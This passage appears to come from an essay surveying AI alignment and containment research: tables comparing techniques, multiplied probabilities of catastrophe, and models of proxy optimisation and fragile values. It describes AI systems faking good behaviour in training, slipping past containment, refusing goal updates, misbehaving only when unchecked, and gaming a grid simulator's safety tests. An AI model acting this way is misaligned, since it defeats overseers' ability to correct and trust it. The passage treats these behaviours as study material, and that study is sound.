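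| Technique | How it works | Affordable? | Holds up if systems learn to deceive early? | Holds up if systems collude? | Holds up if good behaviour in training carries over badly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers and training favours the ones they prefer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written principles | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | Yes | No | No | No |
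| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find concepts such as honesty inside the system and adjust them | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |

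(For iterated amplification, Dung and Mai's table is inconsistent with their text on deception and collusion.) The other three conditions are sudden leaps in ability, narrow training that causes much broader misbehavior, and answers that are as hard to check as to produce.

The three feedback-based techniques that need few extra resources share nearly all their weaknesses. If a system learns to fake good behaviour early on, for example, it may fool the human raters, the AI rater and the weaker supervisor. Using all three therefore gives much less protection than three independent techniques would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from the extra resources they need, which companies in a race may not be willing to spend. Dung and Mai find debate combined with representation engineering more promising, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. According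 to their table, both could still fail if training carries over badly to new situations, as could every other technique except Scientist AI.

These judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory. They count a condition against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with the same weakness need not fail at the same time. They also leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished system, which they consider promising additions because such controls work so differently from alignment techniques. If they are right, combining an alignment technique with a form of containment may work better than combining two alignment techniques.

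### When both have to fail

A system with the wrong goal causes disaster only if containment also fails. The chance of disaster is therefore the chance that the goal is wrong multiplied by the chance that containment fails *given* that the goal is wrong. With the earlier figures of 40 per cent for a wrong goal and 31 per cent for a containment failure within ten years, the chance of disaster is about 12 per cent. But those figures don't account for the system's own attempts to get past containment. If a system with a wrong goal would find a gap 90 per cent of the time, the chance of disaster is 36 per cent, and containment has reduced the risk by only four percentage points.

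The forum reply to Soares multiplies four probabilities for the first AGI project. It gives a 35 per cent chance that the AI pursues goals in a way that would make it want to take over if it were misaligned and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that alignment fails. It then gives the misaligned AI a 75 per cent chance of getting access to the outside world and an 80 per cent chance of being powerful enough to cause catastrophe. The chance that all four happen is 5.25 per cent. On these numbers, alignment is three times as likely to succeed as containment, partly because the developers might never try to contain the system, in which case containment is certain to fail.

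These figures are guesses, as the reply acknowledges. A more pessimistic set of 65, 85, 85 and 95 per cent gives about a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the first project would still probably avoid one. The main danger comes from repetition, because every project has to avoid catastrophe and there may be a great many of them. If each had an independent 5.25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, twenty projects would carry a total risk of 66 per cent. The reply puts the overall risk at about 25 per cent, on the assumption that people will get better at alignment and monitoring, partly with the help of earlier AIs, and that the outcomes of different projects are correlated.

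So several things must go wrong within a project to cause a catastrophe, but it takes only one such project. Most of the risk comes from methods that work at first and fail on later, stronger systems, or from less careful groups that build such systems after the first group has succeeded. The reply concludes that limiting the number of groups able to build AGI matters as much as finding methods that work on stronger systems.

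In the older tradition's view, if the first system is a perfectly aligned singleton, people need to be lucky only once rather than with each new project, because that system can prevent the later projects. If the first system is merely contained, it might give people useful advice, but somebody else would have to stop the other projects.

### Goals and oversight as separate routes to survival

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) also treats alignment and control as alternatives. It describes four ways humanity might survive AI for thousands of years. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, which the paper calls alignment. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system with goals that do give it a reason,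 which the paper calls oversight.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Disaster occurs only if all four fail. To estimate its probability, they multiply the chance that the first slice fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk of disaster is 6.25 per cent. At 10 per cent each the risk is 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is one in 10,000. An imagined enthusiast for alignment, who gives the barriers a 10 per cent chance of working, a ban 20, alignment 50 and oversight 40, gets a 21.6 per cent risk of disaster. Modest disagreements about each slice can therefore lead to very large disagreements about the total risk.

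Alignment that only requires people to survive is a much easier target than perfect alignment. Under this definition, a system that cares only about obscure mathematics, and can study it without getting in anyone's way, would count as aligned even though it would do nothing to cure diseases or prevent wars. The chance of a goal that is good enough for survival may therefore be much higher than the chance of a perfect goal. Only the chance of survival-level alignment can fairly be compared with the chance of containment, because containment by itself also offers little beyond survival.

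Cappelen and colleagues still see serious obstacles to alignment. Companies want AI workers that promote their interests against other companies, which gives those workers goals that conflict with other people's. AIs also need resources that people use, and they may resist human control. If somebody built a harmless AI that left for space, companies would go back to working on one they could use.

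Oversight can fail because every safeguard depends at some point on a fallible person or device, such as an inspector or an off switch. Small risks also add up over thousands of years. People might use AI to improve their safeguards, but some new abilities would probably still arrive before the safeguards against them. And after each success, developers are tempted to build something more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that much of this applies to alignment too.

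Multiplying the chances of failure works only if the list of ways to survive is complete. In a reply, Dung points out that many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, might keep one another in check. People would then survive even though nothing had stopped AI from becoming powerful, no goal had come out right and nobody was overseeing the systems. Leaving out possibilities like this makes disaster look too likely, while leaving out a way to be destroyed makes it look too unlikely. Dung therefore suggests using a list of ways to survive to set an upper limit on the chance of disaster, and a list of ways to be destroyed to set a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

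Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this and add a world of many AIs as a fifth way to survive, though they doubt that they have missed much else. In a simple model, each superintelligence has an even chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have an even chance of losing everything. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and people might keep about half of all resources if the AIs bargain peacefully. A cautious person would prefer that. But the AIs might fight instead, the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity despite the others, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe reduced their abilities.

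Another critic argues that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction, because countries often have opposing goals and usually don't annihilate one another. The reply is that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, and people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer for a single system far beyond human control. It is less convincing for a contained system, because limiting what an AI can do can keep the two sides comparable in strength.

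### Can a safeguard make the disaster worse?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a 2024 paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that a safeguard can be worse than nothing, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually, and from a greater height, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

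Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures are likely to make AI more powerful by the time of its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't add the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, since most readers will reject the conclusion and must then decide which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't grow more dangerous with time. Containment looks more like the chalk, because it lets developers keep making a system more capable without an accident to stop them.

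An optimist would reject the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and one such period could be enough to cause failure. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever reach zero, but they don't show that failure is certain. The risk might fall fast enough that its total over time stays small, as might the risk to a goal under revision.

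Others accept that a failure will come and propose to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think this can help in particular cases, but that undoing widespread harm is even harder than preventing it, because harm that is easy to cause can take extraordinary control to reverse. They also accept that some measures can both help prevent a failure and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab when she slipped, so she might be better off with them even though she fell from a greater height.

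The third kind of reply is that the argument looks only at the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first explosion kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but they say AI may be different, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones, and safeguards that made AI look safe might attract money and bring the final disaster forward.

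The argument therefore depends on whether an early failure would make developers stop. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end dangerous AI development for good, and a late failure would kill eight billion. Then a safeguard that prevents the early failure saves lives on average only if the remaining chance of the late one is below 1 in 800,000. If developers would carry on after the early failure, the late one is equally likely with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard saves 10,000 lives.

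Past accidents have only sometimes held back a technology. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, but that cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. They suggest preparing to use any AI accident to win support for a ban, and in their reply to critics they stress that they don't recommend causing an accident. An early accident seems unlikely to reliably stop every developer in the world for good, and without a lasting worldwide stop, the case against containment is much weaker.

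The argument would not apply to a perfect goal, because a perfect goal would remove the cause of the failure instead of delaying the failure. But techniques that make a goal only somewhat better have the same problem as containment. They might keep a system well behaved until it was far more powerful, when the remaining error would matter more than it would have at the start.

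## How can a goal that is mostly right lead to an outcome that is worthless?

An error that does little harm in a weak system might do a lot of harm in a strong one. The extreme version of this worry, called the fragility of value, is that strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of human values gives an outcome with almost no value. Yudkowsky made this claim in a 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*, and illustrated it with thought experiments. Other researchers have since proved that it holds under some conditions and fails under others.

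### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. The experience might be wonderful, such as an evening with old friends. But the billionth replay scores as highly as the first, so the mind has no reason to try anything else.

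In two other examples, a different value is missing. One mind cares about good feelings but not about whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this second kind of mind is possible. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but he thinks more than one omission would do so on its own.

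Yudkowsky argues that a mind can explore efficiently without boredom, so the usefulness of boredom doesn't mean that any successful mind would have it. A machine that has to choose dinner on 10,000 nights, for example, will try new dishes as long as it expects to find a better one, then order the best dish every night. People want some novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a peculiarity of human evolution.

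Human values overlap, so the boredom example is less clear-cut than it looks. A mind that lacked boredom but still valued learning and meeting new people could not satisfy those values by replaying one evening. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would also deny that the outcome was worthless. The example shows that omitting one value could ruin the future if nothing else in the goal makes up for it, but not how many human values would be this damaging to omit.

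### Goodhart's law

People run into a milder form of the problem whenever they aim at a measurement. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that counts its publications. At first, trying to publish more leads to more good research. But time is limited, and eventually the easiest way to raise the count is to publish many variations of the same paper.

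A more capable system has more ways to do this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical superintelligent program that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The program loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises its score but also increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less capable program might not have found either trick.

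A proxy can be accurate almost everywhere and still fail when a planner searches enough options for the highest score. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, and the proxy correctly scores 999 of them between 0 and 90. It scores the last one at 100, but that plan would be a disaster. A weak planner that considers ten plans at random and picks the highest-scoring one has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the disaster. With the same proxy, a planner that considers 500 has a 50 per cent chance, and one that considers all 1,000 is certain to choose it.

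### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

A proxy can also fail because of competition for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with several attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

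Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a score, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100, so the best arrangement is 5 on each, a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, a total of 18. The designers tell the system to maximise only the first two, because these are easier to measure. At first this helps, since revenue and engagement were too low. But the system keeps going past 5 and ends with about 7.1 for each of the two and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1.

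Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, even though the proxy doesn't penalize those attributes. If an unlisted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

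This need not be a disaster, because the gains might outweigh the losses. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the losses exceed the gains by an arbitrarily large amount. The first condition is that moving too far in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or very bad. (In mathematical terms, for any given amount of value, the set of worlds that the resources allow and that are worth at least that amount must be compact.) This tends to be true when each further unit of a good thing adds less value or takes more resources to obtain. The second condition is that at least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

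Suppose a factory can produce one more unit of goods for every unit of clean air it gives up, and each unit of goods is worth 1. Losing the first unit of clean air does 0.5 of harm, and each further unit lost does twice as much harm as the one before. After two units, people have gained 2 and lost 1.5, so they are better off. After three they are worse off by 0.5, after ten by about 500, and after twenty by about 500,000. A robot that counts only goods will keep going until the air can't get any worse, so the outcome depends on where that limit is. If the air can get only two units worse, the robot leaves people better off.

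### Whether good things can replace one another

How bad the result is also depends on whether more of one good thing can make up for less of another. Suppose people have 10 units to divide between two goods, x and y, and a system receives a proxy that rewards only x. The system will give all 10 units to x, whatever the true value function is. The table shows how good that outcome is under three value functions.

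| Units of x and y | Proxy | True value if it is x + y | If it is √x + √y | If it is √(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 9.9 and 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 3.46 | 0.99 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |

If value is x + y, the goods are perfect substitutes, like gas and electric heating for someone who only wants to be warm, and a proxy that leaves one out does no harm. If value is √x + √y, each good has diminishing returns but is still worth having without the other, and maximising the proxy loses 29 per cent of the value. If value is √(xy), each good is worthless without the other, like food and water, and maximising the proxy loses all the value. Even then, the system would keep 60 per cent of the value if it stopped at 9 units of one good and 1 of the other.

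When a goal is mostly right, the loss depends heavily on how the goods people value combine. Suppose people value ten goods, and a system has 10 units of resources to divide among them, but its goal includes only nine. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, the best possible total is 10. A system that divides everything equally among the nine goods in its goal gets 9.49, so leaving out a tenth of the goods loses about 5 per cent of the value. If total value is instead the product of the ten amounts, the same division is worth nothing, because the amount of the omitted good is zero.

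Much of the disagreement about fragility is therefore about how good things combine. The philosopher William MacAskill has treated the value of a future as a product of factors, so a zero on any of them would make the whole future worthless. Yudkowsky's examples have the same form, because a future that lacked either conscious experience or variety would be worth almost nothing, whatever else it contained. Other losses look more like the square roots. A future without music would be poorer, but hardly anyone would call it worthless. Most people's values probably include some of each kind, so a list with one item missing might be nearly as good as the full list or nearly useless, depending on the item.

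### When a proxy leaves people worse off than before

Neth admires the 2020 model but thinks its main theorem relies on the wrong condition. One problem, he argues, is that the condition is too weak, because it can hold even when maximising the proxy leaves people somewhat better off. In his example, people care about happiness and beauty, true value is the sum of the two, and adding to either takes more resources the more of it they already have. They start with 2 of each, for a total of 4. A system that maximises only happiness drives beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so the total rises slightly, but pursuing both would have raised it to about 6.64. If people had started with 3 of each, the same system would have reduced their total from 6 to about 4.25.

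The two starting points show that whether a proxy seems to have failed depends on what its outcome is compared with. Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the best possible outcome from the loss relative to the present. Starting with 2 of each, the first loss is about 2.4 and the second is slightly negative, which means the outcome is slightly better than the present.

Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any value function with a worst possible score. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, no proxy can make them arbitrarily bad, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though proxies can still do harm.

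He suggests a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some unlisted attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's world. When it holds, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than they started, because it drives unlisted attributes to their minimum. In the ten-unit example with √x + √y, the condition holds if people start with 5 of each, because their world is worth about 4.47 and no world without y is worth more than 3.16. It fails if they start with 1 of each and leave the other 8 units unused, because that world is worth only 2 and maximising the proxy improves on it.

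This condition seems easier to judge than the original one. For a superintelligence, the question is whether a world with no freedom, say, or no conscious experience could be better than the present one if it had enough of everything else. Someone who answers no should expect a system whose goal omits that attribute to leave people worse off if it optimises for long enough. Neth stresses that the result is only about the long run. The model does not determine how quickly things go wrong or how much good the proxy does first.

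### Leaving the rest alone, or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to stop the robot from changing anything its goal doesn't mention. If the website's system had to keep diversity and well-being unchanged, it could raise revenue and engagement only with unused resources, and any gain on the proxy would be a real gain. But the designers left those attributes out because they couldn't measure them or hadn't thought of them, and a robot can't easily hold constant many things that nobody has written down.

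The second remedy is to keep updating the proxy. In the ten-unit example with √x + √y, suppose the system has reached 9 units of x and 1 of y. A small additional amount of y would be worth three times as much as the same amount of x. A person who sees this can tell the system to pursue y instead, then check again before it goes too far the other way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a series of such corrections can keep improving the world, as long as the system changes things slowly enough for people to react.

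They must also assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. Without this assumption, a robot might destroy an enormous amount of y between two checks for a tiny gain in x, and the only way to guarantee that people don't lose is to switch it off at once. They also show that the two remedies work better together. If the person always lists the attributes that would add the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged, the world moves towards the best possible state.

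Neth doubts that people could follow this recipe, because they would need to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true value in every situation. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a looser version, in which people let the system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when they notice things getting worse, and try again with a better one. They would only need to know whether things are improving. But the harm might take years to appear, or people might blame it on something else.

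Both versions also assume that the system lets people change its goal or switch it off, but a system that protects its goal has reason to refuse. Updating the goal is therefore most useful before the first critical try, when people can still overrule the system. After that, it works only if the system is corrigible.

### One misjudged state

All the proxies so far leave something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks what can happen when the goal is close to the right one in other ways. It imagines researchers who can't make an agent's value function identical to the human one, but can guarantee that it passes some test of similarity before they let the agent optimise the world. The paper asks how strict the test must be to exclude the worst goals.

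They define an optimiser as a rule that takes an amount of optimising power, a value function and the starting probabilities of states of the world, and gives new probabilities for those states. With no power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected score on the value function. As power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states that the agent rates highest. In one common version, a state's new probability is proportional to p × e^(kg), where p is its starting probability, k is the optimising power and g is the agent's score for it.

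They call an agent's value function η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and all starting probabilities, the expected *human* value ends up no higher than some number η as power grows without limit. If η is the value of the worst possible state, they call the function "catastrophic". The definition is demanding, because a goal that ruins the world under most optimisers but not all doesn't count.

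Their simplest example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Each of two trains can go straight on or turn. If only one train turns, there is a delay, but if both turn, they crash. The agent agrees with people about everything except the crash.

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
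| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the crash starts with a 1 per cent chance and each of the other three outcomes with a 33 per cent chance. Under the formula above, more optimising power first helps people and then ruins them.

| Optimising power | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
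| 100 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At a power of 10, the agent mostly avoids delays and would please anyone who judged it by average results. With a 1 per cent starting chance, the crash becomes the most likely outcome at a power of about 35. Making that starting chance a million times smaller would only raise the required power to about 173. These figures come from one formula, and nobody knows how to measure a real system's optimising power on the same scale.

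For a world with a finite number of states, Cross and colleagues prove two theorems about a test that limits how often the agent and people disagree. The first assumes that people don't value all states equally and regard none as perfect, so every score they give is below 1. A catastrophic goal can then pass any test that allows even one disagreement. The agent needs only to give the worst state a 1, as the railway agent does. With two switches, this mistake affects one state in four. With twenty switches there are 1,048,576 states, so an agent could be right about more than 99.9999 per cent of them and still aim for the worst one.

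The second theorem covers the case in which people give some states a perfect 1 and use at least three different scores in all. For a goal to be catastrophic in this case, the agent has to misjudge every perfect state as well as the worst one. Otherwise, a state that people consider perfect would tie for the agent's favourite, and some optimisers would choose it. If 50 states out of 1,000 are perfect, a catastrophic goal needs at least 51 errors, so a test that limits disagreement to 5 per cent would exclude every such goal. The more states people consider perfect, the more errors a catastrophic goal needs. But an agent that tied the worst state with a perfect one would pass the test and might still choose the worst.

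### Errors that testing would miss

Real situations vary continuously, so it is impossible to check every one. In their second model, Cross and colleagues describe a world by a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of atoms in a box. Value changes smoothly from one state to the next. The test now allows small differences in score and limits only the probability of a larger one. They prove that some catastrophic goal will pass the test, however strict these limits are and whatever people value.

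The proof constructs such a goal by taking the human value function and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, so that this state gets the highest score. It also flattens the extremes slightly and adds a matching dip elsewhere. If the spike is thin enough, random testing will almost certainly miss it. For example, if it covers a trillionth of all states, a million random tests have about a one in a million chance of landing on it. Testers who already knew the worst state could check it directly, but they would miss a spike right beside it, which would be almost as bad.

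A test that limits the error in every state would work. Suppose the agent's score is always within 0.05 of the human score. At worst, the agent overrates its favourite state by 0.05 and underrates the truly best state by 0.05, so its favourite is at most 0.1 worse than the best. With errors this small, the railway agent could never prefer the crash. Errors that are small in every state therefore do little harm, however powerful the system is. The theorem shows that being right in nearly every state is not enough to make a goal safe.

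In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a plain-language account, Cross acknowledges this but doubts that anyone could guarantee closeness everywhere, because a large error can go unnoticed in a tiny region. Here the theorem supports the older worry about the smile-maximiser, whose disagreement with people appeared only in a situation that its testers couldn't create. A superintelligence would look for new situations of this kind, because those are the ones that could score higher than anything people have tried.

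### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

The third model is again about attributes. The agent now values all of them, but people can still be disappointed. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant's agent that values both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Depending on how the agent weighs quantity against satisfaction, it might serve a few excellent dinners or an enormous number of terrible ones.

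An agent that values every attribute will always improve one if it can do so without reducing another. It therefore ends up on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where more of one good thing means less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible outcomes are bounded, some agent of this kind will end up at the point on the frontier that is worst for people. An η-catastrophic goal that values every attribute exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

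This also limits the damage. In the ten-unit example with √x + √y, the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, where one good gets all ten units, and each is worth 3.16. So an agent that cares about both goods can't leave people with less than 3.16, however badly it weighs them. Cross and colleagues note that a goal can lead to the very worst outcome only if the possible outcomes form a rather unnatural shape. Shapes that rule out even partial catastrophes also exist, but they are equally unnatural.

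The kind of error in the goal also matters. Suppose an agent gives x three times the weight it should but correctly accounts for the diminishing returns of each good, so that it maximises 3√x + √y. It will choose 9 units of x and 1 of y, which keeps 89 per cent of the value if true value is √x + √y and 60 per cent if it is √(xy). An agent that maximises 2x + y has a smaller error in the weights but ignores diminishing returns. A unit of x always adds more to its total than a unit of y, so it chooses 10 units of x and none of y, which is worthless if true value is √(xy). Roughly correct weights may therefore be good enough, as long as the goal reflects that people don't want all of one thing and none of another.

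### Possible or likely?

These theorems prove that catastrophic goals exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spiked goal "not particularly natural". For example, nobody teaching an agent about railways would expect it to learn that crashes are bad in every case but one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural goals that pass a strict enough test to be well aligned.

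Estimating how likely a catastrophic goal is requires knowing which goals training tends to produce. Some evidence suggests that trained systems favour simple functions over complicated ones. This would make a goal with an arbitrary spike less likely, but it could make other mistakes more likely, since the visual pattern of a smile may be simpler than happiness. How simple something is also depends on the language used to describe it. The spiked goal is easy to state in a language that has a single word for "safe except for this one crash". In an informal account, Cross reports that the choice of language can make a catastrophe come out as likely or as unlikely as one pleases, so an estimate would have to be based on how real training works.

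Marklund and colleagues try to go beyond showing that such failures can happen by asking how much a goal would have to contain to be safe on average. They compare two systems that know nothing about what people want. The first acts at random. If it were a robot, it would probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligence that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal, and it might rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between these two outcomes. In their model, an incompetent system is safe whatever its goal, because causing a catastrophe takes competence.

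They then prove that a very capable agent with a fixed goal can stay above the threshold only if the goal contains a minimum amount of information about human values. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the goal must pick out. The goal must pick out many because most will turn out to be unattainable. They suggest that for a coding agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and the agent might need millions or billions of them, which is more information than any developer could supply.

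The amount of information required depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In a simplified version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one in a hundred is safe, that people want the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time, and that any given outcome has a one in a billion chance of being attainable. The theorem then gives a minimum of only about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is less than many films take up. The true requirement could be higher. The minimum reaches billions of terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that finding even one takes terabytes of instruction.

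The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other. People don't learn values this way. A child who learns not to pull one cat's tail usually leaves other cats alone. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where learning about one outcome tells the agent about the whole group. They argue that the second factor could stay just as large, because if one outcome in a group is unattainable, similar ones often are too. But they still assume nothing carries over from one group to another, and they leave more realistic kinds of learning for future work. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a superintelligence's idea of human values would carry over to situations unlike anything in its training, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

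Their other main result is more hopeful. However little information people provide, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will let the agent do better than a system given no information. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too much pressure leads to catastrophe and too little achieves nothing. The railway agent at a power of 10 is an example. Cross and colleagues likewise suggest limiting optimisation pressure, for instance with quantilizers, which choose randomly among the better options instead of always taking the best. But Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a safe level exists. A developer who made the railway agent stronger would see its average results improve for a while, but couldn't tell from those results how much further the power could rise before they collapsed.

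## What kinds of future could a partly correct goal produce?

How bad the outcome is depends on the kind of error in the goal as well as its size. The railway agent misjudged one outcome out of four and crashed the trains, but an agent that gave one good three times its proper weight could still keep most of the value. The table gives six kinds of error, using the example of a superintelligence that runs an island of 10,000 people and whose builders wanted it to help the islanders live well.

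| Kind of error | What is wrong with the goal | What the islanders get | What the damage depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | It leaves out friendship | Everyone is healthy, safe and entertained, and lives alone | Whether other good things can make up for the missing one |
| Wrong weights | Safety counts 100 times too much | Nobody may swim, cycle or have a drink | How wrong the weights are, and whether the system allows for diminishing returns |
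| Right words, wrong things | "Islanders" includes the worms in the soil | The worms outnumber the people, so the island becomes a compost heap | What the words cover |
| Frozen values | It follows what people valued in 2026 | A good life at first, then rules that nobody can change | How much people would have learned later |
| Reversed sign | A plus has become a minus | The most miserable island the system can make | How well the system understands what people value |
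| Distorted care | The system also likes quiet | It keeps people safe and alters them so that they never argue | What else the system wants, and whether it asks for consent |

A system can make several of these mistakes at once, and some mistakes fit more than one description. For example, if a system puts everyone in a pleasant simulation, its goal may leave out contact with reality, or it may mistake something else for happiness.

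Yudkowsky and Soares discuss most of these errors in the online answers that accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they return to the mind without boredom. They don't expect anyone to build it, because engineers who could give a machine everything except a taste for novelty could almost certainly also stop it from acting before it was finished. They think a real system's errors would be messier.

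### Caring about people in the wrong way

Suppose a machine wants free people to get what they want. If it grants every wish within some budget of energy and materials, a single person could end humanity by wishing for it. The machine might keep people apart so that they can't kill each other, but all except the most careful could still ruin their own minds with badly chosen wishes. If it satisfies every desire people now have, it will satisfy spite and vengeance as well as love. And if it counts nearly all living things as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

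A machine with a partly correct goal could mishandle changes in human values in two ways. It might always govern by the values of the 2020s, which is the same fault as that of the ancient Greeks' machine described earlier. Or it might let values change but steer them towards its own odd tastes, until people approve of things that would horrify them now.

Distorted care may be harder to notice because the system does care. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to conservation. People who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. They would be preserving a version of nature changed to fit their other values. A machine that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise change people to suit its own preferences.

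Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, and mostly expect a superintelligence not to care about people in any of these ways. A long list of ways to fail also doesn't show that failure is likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on improving the long-term future, points out that almost every way of arranging matter fails to make a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. Yudkowsky and Soares would say AI is different, because they think developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what results. The list is therefore most worrying if developers can't choose which kind of care a superintelligence has for people.

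### Good behaviour and good values

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it is. They accept that someone who knew what they were doing could in principle design an AI that tolerated some error. But they don't think an AI that acts well 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent good, or that it would give people a future that was 95 per cent good.

Three assistants might each behave well in 95 of 100 tests. The first cares about people but is sometimes careless. The second wants high ratings and misbehaves only when it is sure nobody will check. The third cares about everyone who can complain, and its five failures involve people who can't. If they became superintelligent, the first would probably make fewer mistakes, the second might seize control of the ratings, and the third might build a world that is very good for articulate adults but neglects people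 who can't complain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish between giving an AI some human values and giving it all of them with a low weight. Suppose one AI has only nine values, which are the ten most important human values, all except freedom. It uses everything within reach for those nine, and nobody is free. A second AI has all ten values, but they make up only a billionth of what it cares about. If it gives people a billionth of its resources, they can live well in every respect. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²², so people would get about ten trillion of them. People would be much better off under the second AI, even though the first has more in common with them.

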